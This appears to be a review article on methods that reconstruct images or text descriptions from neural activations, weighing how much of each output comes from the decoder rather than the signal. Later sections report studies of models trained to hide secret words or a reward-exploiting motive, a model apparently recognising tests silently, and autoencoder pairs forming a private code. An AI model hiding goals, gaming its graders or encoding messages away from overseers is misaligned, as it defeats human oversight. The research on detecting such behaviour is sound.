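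Other limits of the generator shape the benchmark. Cohen and colleagues use only images for which the classifier's second choice is a class that Stable Diffusion can draw. They repaint no more than half of each image, because with more space Stable Diffusion often just adds another object. The new rankings matched human preferences better than the older ones did. This suggests that the maps are plausible, but people can't tell by looking at a map which pixels the classifier used.

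## Reconstructing an image from its representation

Inversion rebuilds an image from the activations it caused in one layer of the target model. Encoding and decoding a photograph loses some of its detail, and inversion uses this loss to study the encoder. If the layer discarded a detail, the reconstruction blurs it or replaces it with an invented one.

### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, searched directly over the pixels for

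*x*\* = arg min over *x* of [‖Φ(*x*) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ*R*(*x*)]

Here Φ(*x*) is the layer's activations for the image *x*, and Φ₀ is the recorded activations. The penalty *R* combined total variation with a term that penalized extreme pixel values. The search started from random noise. The target model was a close copy of AlexNet.

Many images can cause nearly the same activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a photograph several times from the 1,000 numbers in a network's last layer and got different images that produced nearly the same numbers. Reconstructions of a flamingo photograph contained several flamingos, or parts of them, in different positions and sizes. The differences between such images show which details the layer's activations don't determine.

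The penalty affected the pictures too. Making it 100 times stronger raised the mismatch in the last layer's activations from 5.3% to 8.5% of the average distance between two different photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi still used the strongest penalty for the deep layers, because the closer matches from weaker penalties hardly resembled natural images.

### Averaging over the possibilities

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, a decoder, to turn activations into an image in one pass. They used only the pixel loss, the squared difference from the original photograph. The best possible decoder under this rule outputs

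*f*(φ) = E[*x* | Φ(*x*) = φ]

This is the average of all the natural images that cause the activations φ, with common images counting for more.

Suppose, for example, that the layer records black and white stripes but not which colour comes first. With black as 0 and white as 1, a decoder that picks one version is completely wrong half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5 per pixel. A uniform grey picture always has an error of 0.25. Training therefore favours the grey average, although no photograph of the stripes looks like that.

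Blur is a useful sign that the layer's representation doesn't determine some detail, but a decoder can also add specific content that the representation lacks. Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted three older, hand-designed image descriptions computed from greyscale photographs. The descriptions contained no colour, yet the decoders coloured in sky, sea, grass and trees, often correctly. They left other areas grey and occasionally produced the wrong colour. Decoders for all three descriptions usually produced the same colours, presumably because they had learned from the same photographs.

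Changing the input is a better test. Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a photograph of a red apple to make it green or blue and could still recover the colour from AlexNet's last layer, so those activations must have carried colour information. A change of colour that left the greyscale photograph the same could not have affected a reconstruction from the greyscale descriptions.

### Inventing a typical version

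In 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox built a decoder that produced sharp pictures by filling in plausible detail. It was later used to find preferred images. Its pictures from fc6 were much closer to the originals in pixels than those from Mahendran and Vedaldi's search (an error of 55% compared with 80%), but they matched the recorded activations less well (an error of 48% compared with 19%).

That decoder drew only one picture for each set of activations. Recent methods can draw many. Neukirch and Vielhaben (2025), in *FeatInv*, guided a pretrained diffusion model with a layer's activations to show how a network perceives a photograph. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, used a related technique called flow matching, in which a network moves a random starting point towards an image in small steps. Their method works as follows:

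1. One network predicts the average of the images that fit the activations, in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion uses.
2. Another predicts how much those images vary, and in which places.
3. The method draws a random starting point from this predicted range.
4. A version of Stable Diffusion, guided by the activations, moves the starting point towards a finished image.

With only one step, the method produces roughly the average image, and with more steps it produces one typical image. The table gives results for ConvNeXt, an image classifier. PSNR measures pixel-level accuracy, and higher is better. The last column is the distance between the recorded activations and those the finished image causes.

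| Network evaluations | PSNR | FID | Activation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.87 | 50.75 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 21.63 | 7.04 | 0.053 |
| 20 | 20.78 | 4.19 | 0.052 |

Every row used the same activations and trained networks, although the last row used a more exact method for taking the steps. The pictures became far more realistic while their pixels became slightly less accurate, so a sharper picture is not evidence of a richer representation.

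Reconstructions can also stay realistic when the activations are heavily damaged. When Perera and colleagues compressed the activations strongly and retrained the method, PSNR fell from 20.78 to 16.78. FID rose to only 10.28, so these pictures still looked far more like photographs than the averages from intact activations. *FeatInv* scored highest on MUSIQ, which rates a picture's quality without comparing it to the original, but its pixels were less accurate than those of any other method tested.

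The activation distance is a useful check, and the sharp pictures did better on it than the blurred ones. But it can't reveal invented detail that leaves the activations unchanged. Generating several pictures from the same activations helps more. The activations don't determine the details that vary between pictures, while details that stay the same may come from either the activations or the decoder's own tendencies, like the green grass in 2015.

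Accuracy is more informative when researchers compare target models and treat them all the same way. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* compares SigLIP with SigLIP 2, two families of image encoders with the same architecture and training data but different training objectives. It concludes that image-based objectives preserve more structural detail. It also finds that, for a given architecture, activations on a finer spatial grid keep more visual information.

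### A signal of 6.6 bits

Suppose a signal reveals only which of 100 categories a photograph belongs to. If all the categories are equally common, it carries

log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits

A category label carries less information when some categories are more common than others. An uncompressed colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes about 6.3 million bits.

A decoder without randomness can draw only 100 different pictures from this signal. It receives the same signal for every photograph of a lawn mower, so it draws the same picture each time. The decoder supplies the mower's colour, the angle and the grass, and would draw them the same way even if the mower in the photograph stood on concrete. Adding random noise to the decoder produces more pictures but adds no information about the photograph.

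Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, apply a general rule called the data-processing inequality to such cases:

*I*(target; data) ≥ *I*(target; picture) ≥ *I*(target; judgement)

*I* is the mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing the recorded data can lose information about the target but can't add any. This rule doesn't apply if knowledge of the target enters some other way, such as when a researcher looks at the original photograph to decide which picture to show.

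A common test hides how little the signal may contain. In pairwise identification, a reconstruction succeeds if it is closer to its own original than to another image chosen at random from the test set. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, calculated the expected score. For a decoder that always gets the category right but recovers nothing else, with *k* equally common categories, it is

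accuracy = (1/*k*) · 0.5 + (1 − 1/*k*)

The decoder has to guess only when the other image comes from the same category. Its accuracy is 75% with two categories, 95% with ten and 99.5% with 100. The 6.6 bits needed to identify one of 100 categories are therefore enough for a nearly perfect score.

### Pictures rebuilt from brain activity

Researchers have measured how much the generator contributes to an image most directly when trying to reconstruct what a person was looking at during a functional MRI scan. The scan records activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. A regression predicts an artificial network's features from this activity, and a generator produces an image from those features. The generator usually has to fill in more of the image than in network inversion, because brain recordings are noisy.

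Shirakawa and colleagues tested StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser, two methods that use text-to-image diffusion models to reconstruct what people saw from their brain scans. Both captured the content of the test images in the Natural Scenes Dataset, the large collection of scans for which their developers had reported results. On Deeprecon, a smaller dataset designed so that the training and test images share no categories, the pictures still looked realistic but matched the originals much less well. Even when people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic pictures that were nothing like the shapes.

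An older method, iCNN, gave faithful results on both datasets. It searches for an image whose features in the classifier VGG19 match those predicted from brain activity. Kamitani, one of the researchers, had helped to develop both iCNN and Deeprecon, so this comparison is not fully independent. The finding that the two newer methods failed on simple shapes doesn't depend on the comparison with iCNN.

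The Natural Scenes Dataset turned out to be less varied than its size suggests. It has about 30,000 brain samples per person, but the text features of its images form only about 40 clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis. The test images come largely from the same clusters as the training images. This matters because the features that a linear regression predicts, *ŷ*, are always a weighted sum of the training features *y*ᵢ:

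*ŷ* = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ*y*ᵢ

The brain activity determines only the weights *m*ᵢ. If the training features lie in a few clusters, the predictions tend to stay near those clusters. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse".

To test whether the regression could go beyond its training, they removed one cluster, such as skiing, from the training images and predicted the features of test images from that cluster. For many clusters, it never identified the right cluster (chance was 1 in 40). Pairwise identification was often still above chance, so that score alone would have hidden the failure. They conclude that the realistic pictures mostly combine recognition of a familiar category with details made up by the generator. In their simulations, training on more clusters solved the problem, and the number needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions.

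The same test works for an artificial network. A researcher can leave some classes out of the decoder's training, then give it activations from those classes and from simple shapes. If the decoder reconstructs a triangle as a mountain, it added the mountain itself. Mahendran and Vedaldi had run a similar test with an abstract pattern that belonged to no ImageNet class, and its distinctive features reappeared in the reconstructions from every layer. Their simple penalty contained no learned information about objects or patterns, so this is good evidence that the activations contained those features.

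### Floor, ceiling and bottleneck

Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BrainBits*, measured how much of the brain signal such methods need. They inserted a bottleneck, a linear map that compresses about 14,000 voxels into a short list of numbers, and trained the rest of the translation to use only that list. They repeated this with lists of different lengths.

They also measured a lower and an upper limit for each method. For the lower limit, they replaced the brain data with random numbers in both training and testing, so the pictures reflected only the generator and what it had learned about the dataset. For the upper limit, they gave the generator the true features of the original image, as if these had been decoded perfectly from the brain data.

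The table gives approximate results for Brain-Diffuser. All four measures compare the reconstruction with the original. DreamSim and CLIP use the features of trained networks, while SSIM compares local brightness and structure. The last column shows how much of its normal score the method reached with a bottleneck of 50 numbers.

| Measure | Floor | Ceiling | Score with 50 numbers (% of normal) |
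|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75 |
| CLIP | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95 |
| SSIM | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100 |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89 |

A score is hard to interpret without these limits. A CLIP score of 0.58 is only a quarter of the way from floor to ceiling, while an SSIM of 0.24 is 60% of the way, although it is the lower number. The limits also help in reading the last column, because pictures made without any brain data already reach more than half of the highest possible CLIP score.

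If reconstructions from the true features are poor, the features or the generator are limiting the result, whatever the quality of the brain signal. Shirakawa and colleagues ran a similar check and found that, even with the true features, the two diffusion methods produced the right kind of scene but did not closely match the original image.

Fifty numbers can still carry far more than 6.6 bits, so the bottleneck doesn't show that the method uses only the category. Mayo and colleagues could recover brightness and contrast from even very short lists, while longer lists were better for identifying the main object. About 16 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the lists of 50. The experiment also can't show whether the method failed to use informative brain activity or the scans contained little more useful information.

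All three measurements are easier to make on an artificial network. For the bottleneck, a researcher can compress a layer's activations before they reach the decoder and retrain the decoder for each compressed size. In 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox restricted the signal differently, by replacing every non-zero activation in AlexNet's fc6 layer with the same fixed number. The reconstructions hardly changed, so their decoder relied almost entirely on which of the 4,096 units were active, a pattern that can carry at most 4,096 bits.

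Giving the decoder random activations provides a floor by showing what it produces without information from an image. Dosovitskiy and Brox did this, drawing each activation independently from its usual range of values. Their decoders for the fully connected layers still produced fairly realistic images, so a realistic look doesn't show that the activations hold information about an image. For a method like that of Perera and colleagues, encoding the original photograph with Stable Diffusion's own encoder and decoding it directly provides a ceiling. The method can't recover any detail lost in that process, even if the target model kept it.

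### Null signals and selection

A null signal is an input that carries no information about the image to be reconstructed. Random numbers are one kind, but they may look so unlike real data that the decoder behaves unusually. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, propose using real brain activity from the wrong trial. The method stays exactly as it was trained, and its "neural dependence" is

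Λ = average score with the right signal − average score with the wrong signal

Dividing Λ by the normal score's margin over chance gives the share of the success that depends on having the right signal.

Λ depends on which wrong signals are used. For example, a decoder that recovers only the category might have a pairwise accuracy of 95% with ten equally common categories. With signals from randomly chosen other images, its accuracy drops to about 50%, so Λ is about 45 percentage points, which is all of its success above chance. With signals from other images of the same category, its accuracy stays at 95% and Λ is zero. Only the second comparison shows that the detail within each category came from the generator.

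Zhang and colleagues propose the measure but say it still needs validation on independent data. They note that a positive result within a category doesn't confirm every detail in the picture. For an artificial network, the test takes only a few extra runs. A researcher gives the decoder the activations from a different photograph of a lawn mower and compares the result with the first photograph. If the new reconstruction matches the first photograph as well as the original reconstruction did, the decoder has recovered nothing specific to the first mower.

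The null signal has to go through the whole procedure, including the choice of which pictures to show. The developers of StableDiffusionReconstruction had generated five pictures for each test image and presented the one most similar to the original. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this after shuffling each voxel's values across the test images, which destroyed the link between the brain data and the images. They still obtained convincing examples. If each picture fell at random into one of 40 equally common clusters, a single attempt would hit the right cluster 2.5% of the time. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one hit would be

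1 − (39/40)⁵ ≈ 12%

That is enough to fill a figure with good examples. The same thing could happen in network inversion if a researcher generated several images from the same activations and kept the one closest to the original photograph.

Kamitani and Shirakawa express the value of a convincing picture as a likelihood ratio:

Pr(convincing | information from the target) / Pr(convincing | no such information)

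If "convincing" means realistic, both probabilities are high with a modern generator. They might be 0.95 and 0.90, a ratio of about 1.06, so realism provides almost no evidence. If the test is to pick the original out of 100 candidates, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.01, a ratio of 90.

The second ratio assumes that a spurious picture does no better than chance. If the candidates came from ten categories of ten images each, a decoder that recovered only the category would be right one time in ten, and the ratio would fall to 9. The candidates should therefore come from the same category as the original.

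The choice of similarity measure can also inflate the result. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite a reanalysis they co-authored of images built only from CLIP features predicted from brain activity. Pairwise identification accuracy was about 75% when the images were compared using CLIP features, but close to chance when they were compared using pixel correlation. For the same reason, activations from the inverted layer are a poor measure of a reconstruction's quality, just as FID was for VITAL's images.

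## Text descriptions of activations

Researchers can also decode activations into sentences instead of pictures. The generator is then a language model with general knowledge about people, places and events. Its artifacts are claims that come from this knowledge, or from guessing, rather than from the activations.

### How a verbalizer works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation vector for each token at every layer. To describe one of these vectors from a target model, researchers give a second language model, the verbalizer, a prompt with a placeholder. They replace the verbalizer's own activation at the placeholder with the target model's vector. The verbalizer then completes the prompt or answers a question, and the inserted vector influences what it writes.

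Patchscopes, an early method, inserts the vector of a single token into the verbalizer, which needs no training if it is a copy of the target model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the vectors of all the tokens at one layer into a verbalizer trained on LatentQA, a collection of questions and known answers about activations.

Activation oracles extend this training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million examples of three kinds. Some questions asked about instructions that the target model had received. Others had yes-or-no answers, such as whether a review was positive. The rest asked for the words just before or after the ones the activations came from. Their oracle adds the target model's vector to its own activation instead of replacing it:

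*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the oracle's activation at the placeholder and *v* is the vector from the target model. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so the oracle can accept vectors from different layers, or differences between two vectors, without separate adjustments.

Suppose the target model reads "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and a researcher asks the verbalizer which country this person comes from. The verbalizer answers "Pakistan". The target model may have represented Pakistan in its activations. Alternatively, the activations may contain only the name, and the verbalizer may have inferred the country from it. The verbalizer may also have ignored the activations and guessed. In the last two cases the answer is an artifact of the verbalizer, even if it is correct.

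### A baseline that sees only the text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether an existing benchmark can distinguish these cases. The benchmark asks for simple facts in six categories, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. They compared two verbalization methods with a baseline in which the same language model received the text and the question but no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens. The table gives the average share of correct answers for two models of about 8 billion parameters each.

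| Method | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The text-only baseline did at least as well as the verbalizers, so a high score on this benchmark doesn't show that a verbalizer has extracted any information from the activations beyond what is in the text. The result doesn't rule this out either, because if the target model and the verbalizer have learned the same facts, the answers will be the same whichever model supplies them.

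Li and colleagues also showed that a verbalizer could answer questions using the input text alone. They trained another model to rebuild the input text from the activations, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1. This copy answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, compared with 79% for LIT, but 76% of the questions about which sport an athlete plays, compared with 84% for LIT.

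### Invented people

A fair test needs facts that the target model has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. Li and colleagues therefore trained target models on biographies and interviews of 72 made-up people. In the first version, the facts suited the names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people. In the third, they used fantasy names and facts, so Gravos Brixuna came from Veloria and played Zephyrball.

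LIT named the right country for 72% of the people with the first version and 3% with the second. With the third, LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six attributes, although the target model had learned the facts. The target model itself completed sentences about these people correctly between 50% and 92% of the time, depending on the attribute.

In the shuffled version, LIT named the country that suited the person's name for 94% of the people, although the target model had learned different facts. This shows that LIT drew those answers from the names rather than from what the target model had learned.

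Another possible explanation for the zero scores is that the activations contained no country to report. The target model's input was only "My name is" followed by the name, and the model may not retrieve a person's country until something in the text requires it. Even in that case, a verbalizer that names a country is confabulating.

In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues taught the fantasy facts to the verbalizer but not to the target model. A faithful verbalizer would score zero. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%.

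These scores need a comparison with chance, because this dataset had at most ten possible answers for each attribute. A verbalizer that has learned the list can be right 10% of the time by guessing, or more often if some answers are common. Patchscopes also gets many attempts. It inserts the vector into each of the verbalizer's 32 layers in turn, and the result counts as correct if any of the 32 outputs contains the answer. With *n* independent guesses among ten equally common answers, the chance of at least one hit is

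1 − 0.9ⁿ

If the guesses were independent, the chance level would be 41% for five guesses and 97% for 32. The outputs for neighbouring layers are probably similar, so the true chance level is lower, but the Patchscopes scores still don't show that the verbalizer recalled anything.

LIT gives only one answer, and it averaged 27%. In a companion experiment, where the target model knew the facts but the verbalizer had not learned about the people tested, LIT averaged 24%. Whether the target model knew the facts made little difference, which supports the general warning about verbalizers. But both averages could largely reflect guesses from a familiar list, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the verbalizer recalled facts about particular people.

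Li and colleagues checked the effect of repeated attempts in the shuffled version, where Patchscopes had scored 24% for favourite sports and 27% for board games. A text-only model given the same number of attempts scored 19% for both.

### Secrets that only the target model knows

Karvonen and colleagues had more success at recovering information missing from the text. They tested their activation oracle on 20 versions of the language model Gemma 2, each trained to give hints about a different secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without using it. The oracle had been trained only on the original model, so it had not learned the secret words in training. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

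*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) gives the baseline for this test. Without activations, the oracle's input is identical for all 20 words, so it can't be right more than 5% of the time. All four oracles in the study scored higher. This baseline serves the same purpose as the pictures made from random numbers in the experiments on brain activity.

Verbalizers can therefore convey information that only the target model has. These secrets may be easier to find than the invented biographies, because a secret word probably influences every reply, while a person's favourite drink matters only when someone asks about it. The wider range of training questions may also have helped, since Karvonen and colleagues recovered some biographical facts too. Still, the oracle was wrong about the secret word roughly four times out of five. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026)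 introduces a benchmark that tests for obvious confabulation and for whether an oracle uses the activations or merely recovers the text.

### Natural language autoencoders

Activation oracles need training questions with known answers, and nobody knows everything an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem by training two models together. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Both start as copies of the target model. The pair forms a natural language autoencoder, and its loss is

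*L* = E ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *z* is the text that the verbalizer writes for it, AR(*z*) is the reconstructed activation, and E is the average over many activations and texts. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / E ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

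Training starts with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After that, each training step goes as follows:

1. The verbalizer describes a batch of activations.
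2. The reconstructor turns each description back into an activation.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to a small error.
4. The reconstructor's weights change to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the warm start, and on a penalty for drifting from its style, to keep the text readable. The warm start is thus a prior made up of another model's guesses about what the target model is "thinking about". The researchers acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases.

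The descriptions became more informative during training, although some of the gains were small. When another model used descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations to answer questions about the original text, its accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. But the verbalizers also made many false claims about the text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which the verbalizer described activations from a couplet about a rabbit and quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that was not in the text.

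### How the developers checked the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that separate true claims from false ones. They deleted single claims and remeasured the reconstruction error. Deleting true claims raised the error more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were too noisy to test any one claim reliably.

They also described each of the last ten tokens of a text separately. Claims that recurred across tokens were more often true, and claims about general themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations. But recurring claims are not independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it can repeat a mistake.

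Both checks concern claims about the text, which a reader can verify anyway. Claims about what the target model plans or suspects need a different kind of test. In the couplet, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had chosen "rabbit" as its rhyme before it began the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and computed

Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

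Adding a large enough multiple of Δ to the target model's activation eliminated "rabbit" as a rhyme. The steering succeeded about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common endings.

The edit included the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions to replace the reward for even numbers with a penalty. Steering with the resulting vector produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. The effect was fragile, and the original behaviour did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

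In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) offer a weaker interpretation. Steering with the edited vector may work much like adding a warning about the penalty to the prompt, in which case the experiment doesn't show that the original state was a belief about rewards. Steering also tests the edited vector rather than the original description. Even if the verbalizer had been wrong about the rabbit, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" could still have produced a vector that steers the model toward mice.

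Another check is to vary conditions that should have a predictable effect on the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to study whether Opus 4.6 sometimes suspects a test without mentioning it, since nobody can observe such a suspicion directly. The verbalizer mentioned testing more often for transcripts of tests than for real use. According to Anthropic, it did so for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and for less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Steering the model's activations towards the idea of a test raised the rate of these mentions, and steering them away lowered it. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

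The descriptions clearly track something that differs between tests and real use. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would respond to these manipulations in the same way. The results therefore don't show that the state is a suspicion.

The developers also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the known biases of the systems that score its answers, and to hide this motive. Automated auditors with a natural language autoencoder identified the planted motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for those without one. However, the autoencoder started as a copy of this modified model, so the verbalizer's weights also contained the planted knowledge. An auditor can use a correct answer whether it came from the weights or the activations, but the success doesn't prove that the verbalizer read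 the motive from the activations.

### Starting from false descriptions

An independent replication in 2026 tested how much the results depend on the warm start. The researchers trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and changed only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the first stage.

After the warm start in one run, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with the same sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Fewer than 100 steps of reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely. The descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about the activation, so training replaces it with something more useful. When the researchers instead mixed praise of Carthage into the descriptions, mentions of the city fell to 0.6% within 200 steps.

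In another run, Claude wrote false statements related to the text. The researchers then had another Claude model judge the finished verbalizers' claims about 1,000 new texts.

| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start (%) | Plausible claims after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.70 | 21 | 7.6 |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although 99.3% of the claims from the second were implausible. Training removed content that was the same for every activation, but it hardly corrected false content. With the ordinary warm start, training made the descriptions less plausible.

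The reconstructor may have needed only a few true details. Claude usually quoted the end of the text correctly even when asked to write falsehoods, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims could also have been informative if they varied with the text in a regular way, because the reconstructor could then learn what they stood for.

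The replication covered one small model and used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup. Its autoencoders were also far less accurate than Anthropic's for Opus 4.6, where 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were plausible. The replication's exact percentages may therefore not apply to larger models. One example is still enough to show that autoencoders with similar FVE can differ greatly in how many of their claims are true.

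Larger open models also produced many unsupported claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four autoencoders released by Anthropic for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. When they retrained autoencoders for three models, a combined measure of unsupported claims and poor writing rose with the FVE, whereas the rate of false claims in the Claude experiments stayed flat.

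A language model that saw only a description could still pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

A claim that the text doesn't support can still be true of the activation. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, which explained the behaviour. A judge given only the text would probably have marked the early mentions as confabulations.

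### What the reconstruction error rewards

Suppose passages about dogs cause the activation *u* and passages about baking cause −*u*. One verbalizer writes "dogs" for *u* and "baking" for −*u*, while another writes the reverse. If each is paired with a reconstructor that has learned to map that verbalizer's words back to the right activations, both pairs have zero error and an FVE of 1, even though every description from the second verbalizer is false. Šekrst and Geld summarize the problem as a difference between identifying an activation and describing it, and reconstruction tests only identification.

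A real autoencoder is unlikely to reverse everything, because its reconstructor starts as a language model that has already learned the ordinary meanings of words. But false claims can remain in the descriptions if the reconstructor ignores them. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed single claims in descriptions from the released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer and repeated the reconstruction. The change made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims, though the true share is probably higher because the test is insensitive. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, so most of the score depends on the general subject.

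The activation may not contain the details. A simple classifier trained on the activations was only about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general subject. The verbalizer would then be filling in details such as a king or a quotation, much as an image decoder fills in texture, and training doesn't penalize it for details the reconstructor doesn't use.

The reconstructor can also come to depend on false claims. Dingeto trained autoencoders on artificial texts whose facts were known exactly. In every run with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code, meaning false wording that the reconstruction relied on. As a control, Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer. The reconstruction then depended much less on the coded claims but still depended on the true ones.

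Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the wording and order probably carry little hidden information. But all three changes preserve what a description claims, even when the claim is false, so they would also preserve a code carried by the claims themselves. For example, the name of one king could have come to stand for a whole dynasty.

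The reconstruction error can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give an example with activations of length 1 that are equally likely to point right, left, up or down. Without a description, the best possible prediction has an average squared error of 2. If a description correctly narrows the choice to right or left, predicting "right" gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The average is still 2, so the description earns no extra reward for ruling out half the possibilities.

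Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it use the description to remove the noise. In the example, knowing that the activation points right or left now helps, because the noisy copy may indicate which. On three models, this lowered the share of unsupported claims by 8.5 to 17 percentage points compared with the standard method, while the descriptions stayed about as useful. At least 60% of the claims were still unsupported.

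*Would this change your answer?* (2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps predict how the target model will respond to an edited prompt. The test doesn't involve reconstruction. It compares the prediction with the target model's actual response, so a private code between two models can't by itself raise the score.

### Describing what training changed

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the method to compare two models. They ran the same prompt through an original model and a version with further training, and subtracted one activation from the other:

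Δ = *h*(further trained) − *h*(original)

The verbalizer then described Δ. Subtraction removes much of what the two activations share, including the content of the prompt, so the verbalizer has less text to repeat.

Verbalizers learn to describe whole activations, so the researchers first checked whether they can also describe sums and differences of activations. They used word analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", where the expected result is "queen". Across four models, the verbalizers named the expected word in 80% to 87% of the descriptions and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. A verbalizer might have produced "queen" just by naming a word related to "woman". To rule this out, the researchers looked only at analogies where the activation for the third word alone had never produced the expected answer, and the rate was still 77% to 82%.

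They then compared each original model with 20 versions trained to conceal a secret word, and recovered the word for most of the versions. This is a planted-answer test, like the 2016 experiment with altered classes. It is cleaner than the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 because the verbalizers had learned only from the original models, so the verbalizers' weights did not contain the secrets.

A common word such as "moon" could still turn up by chance, because each description contains many words and the researchers sampled four descriptions for each vector. Counting how often the word appears for models with other secrets would show how often this happens.

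The most informative activations came from tokens before the user's prompt. These activations are the same whatever the user asks, so the secret could not have come from the prompt. The method was less successful with models trained to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. It did better than a baseline without access to the activations, but not as well as the best existing methods for comparing models.
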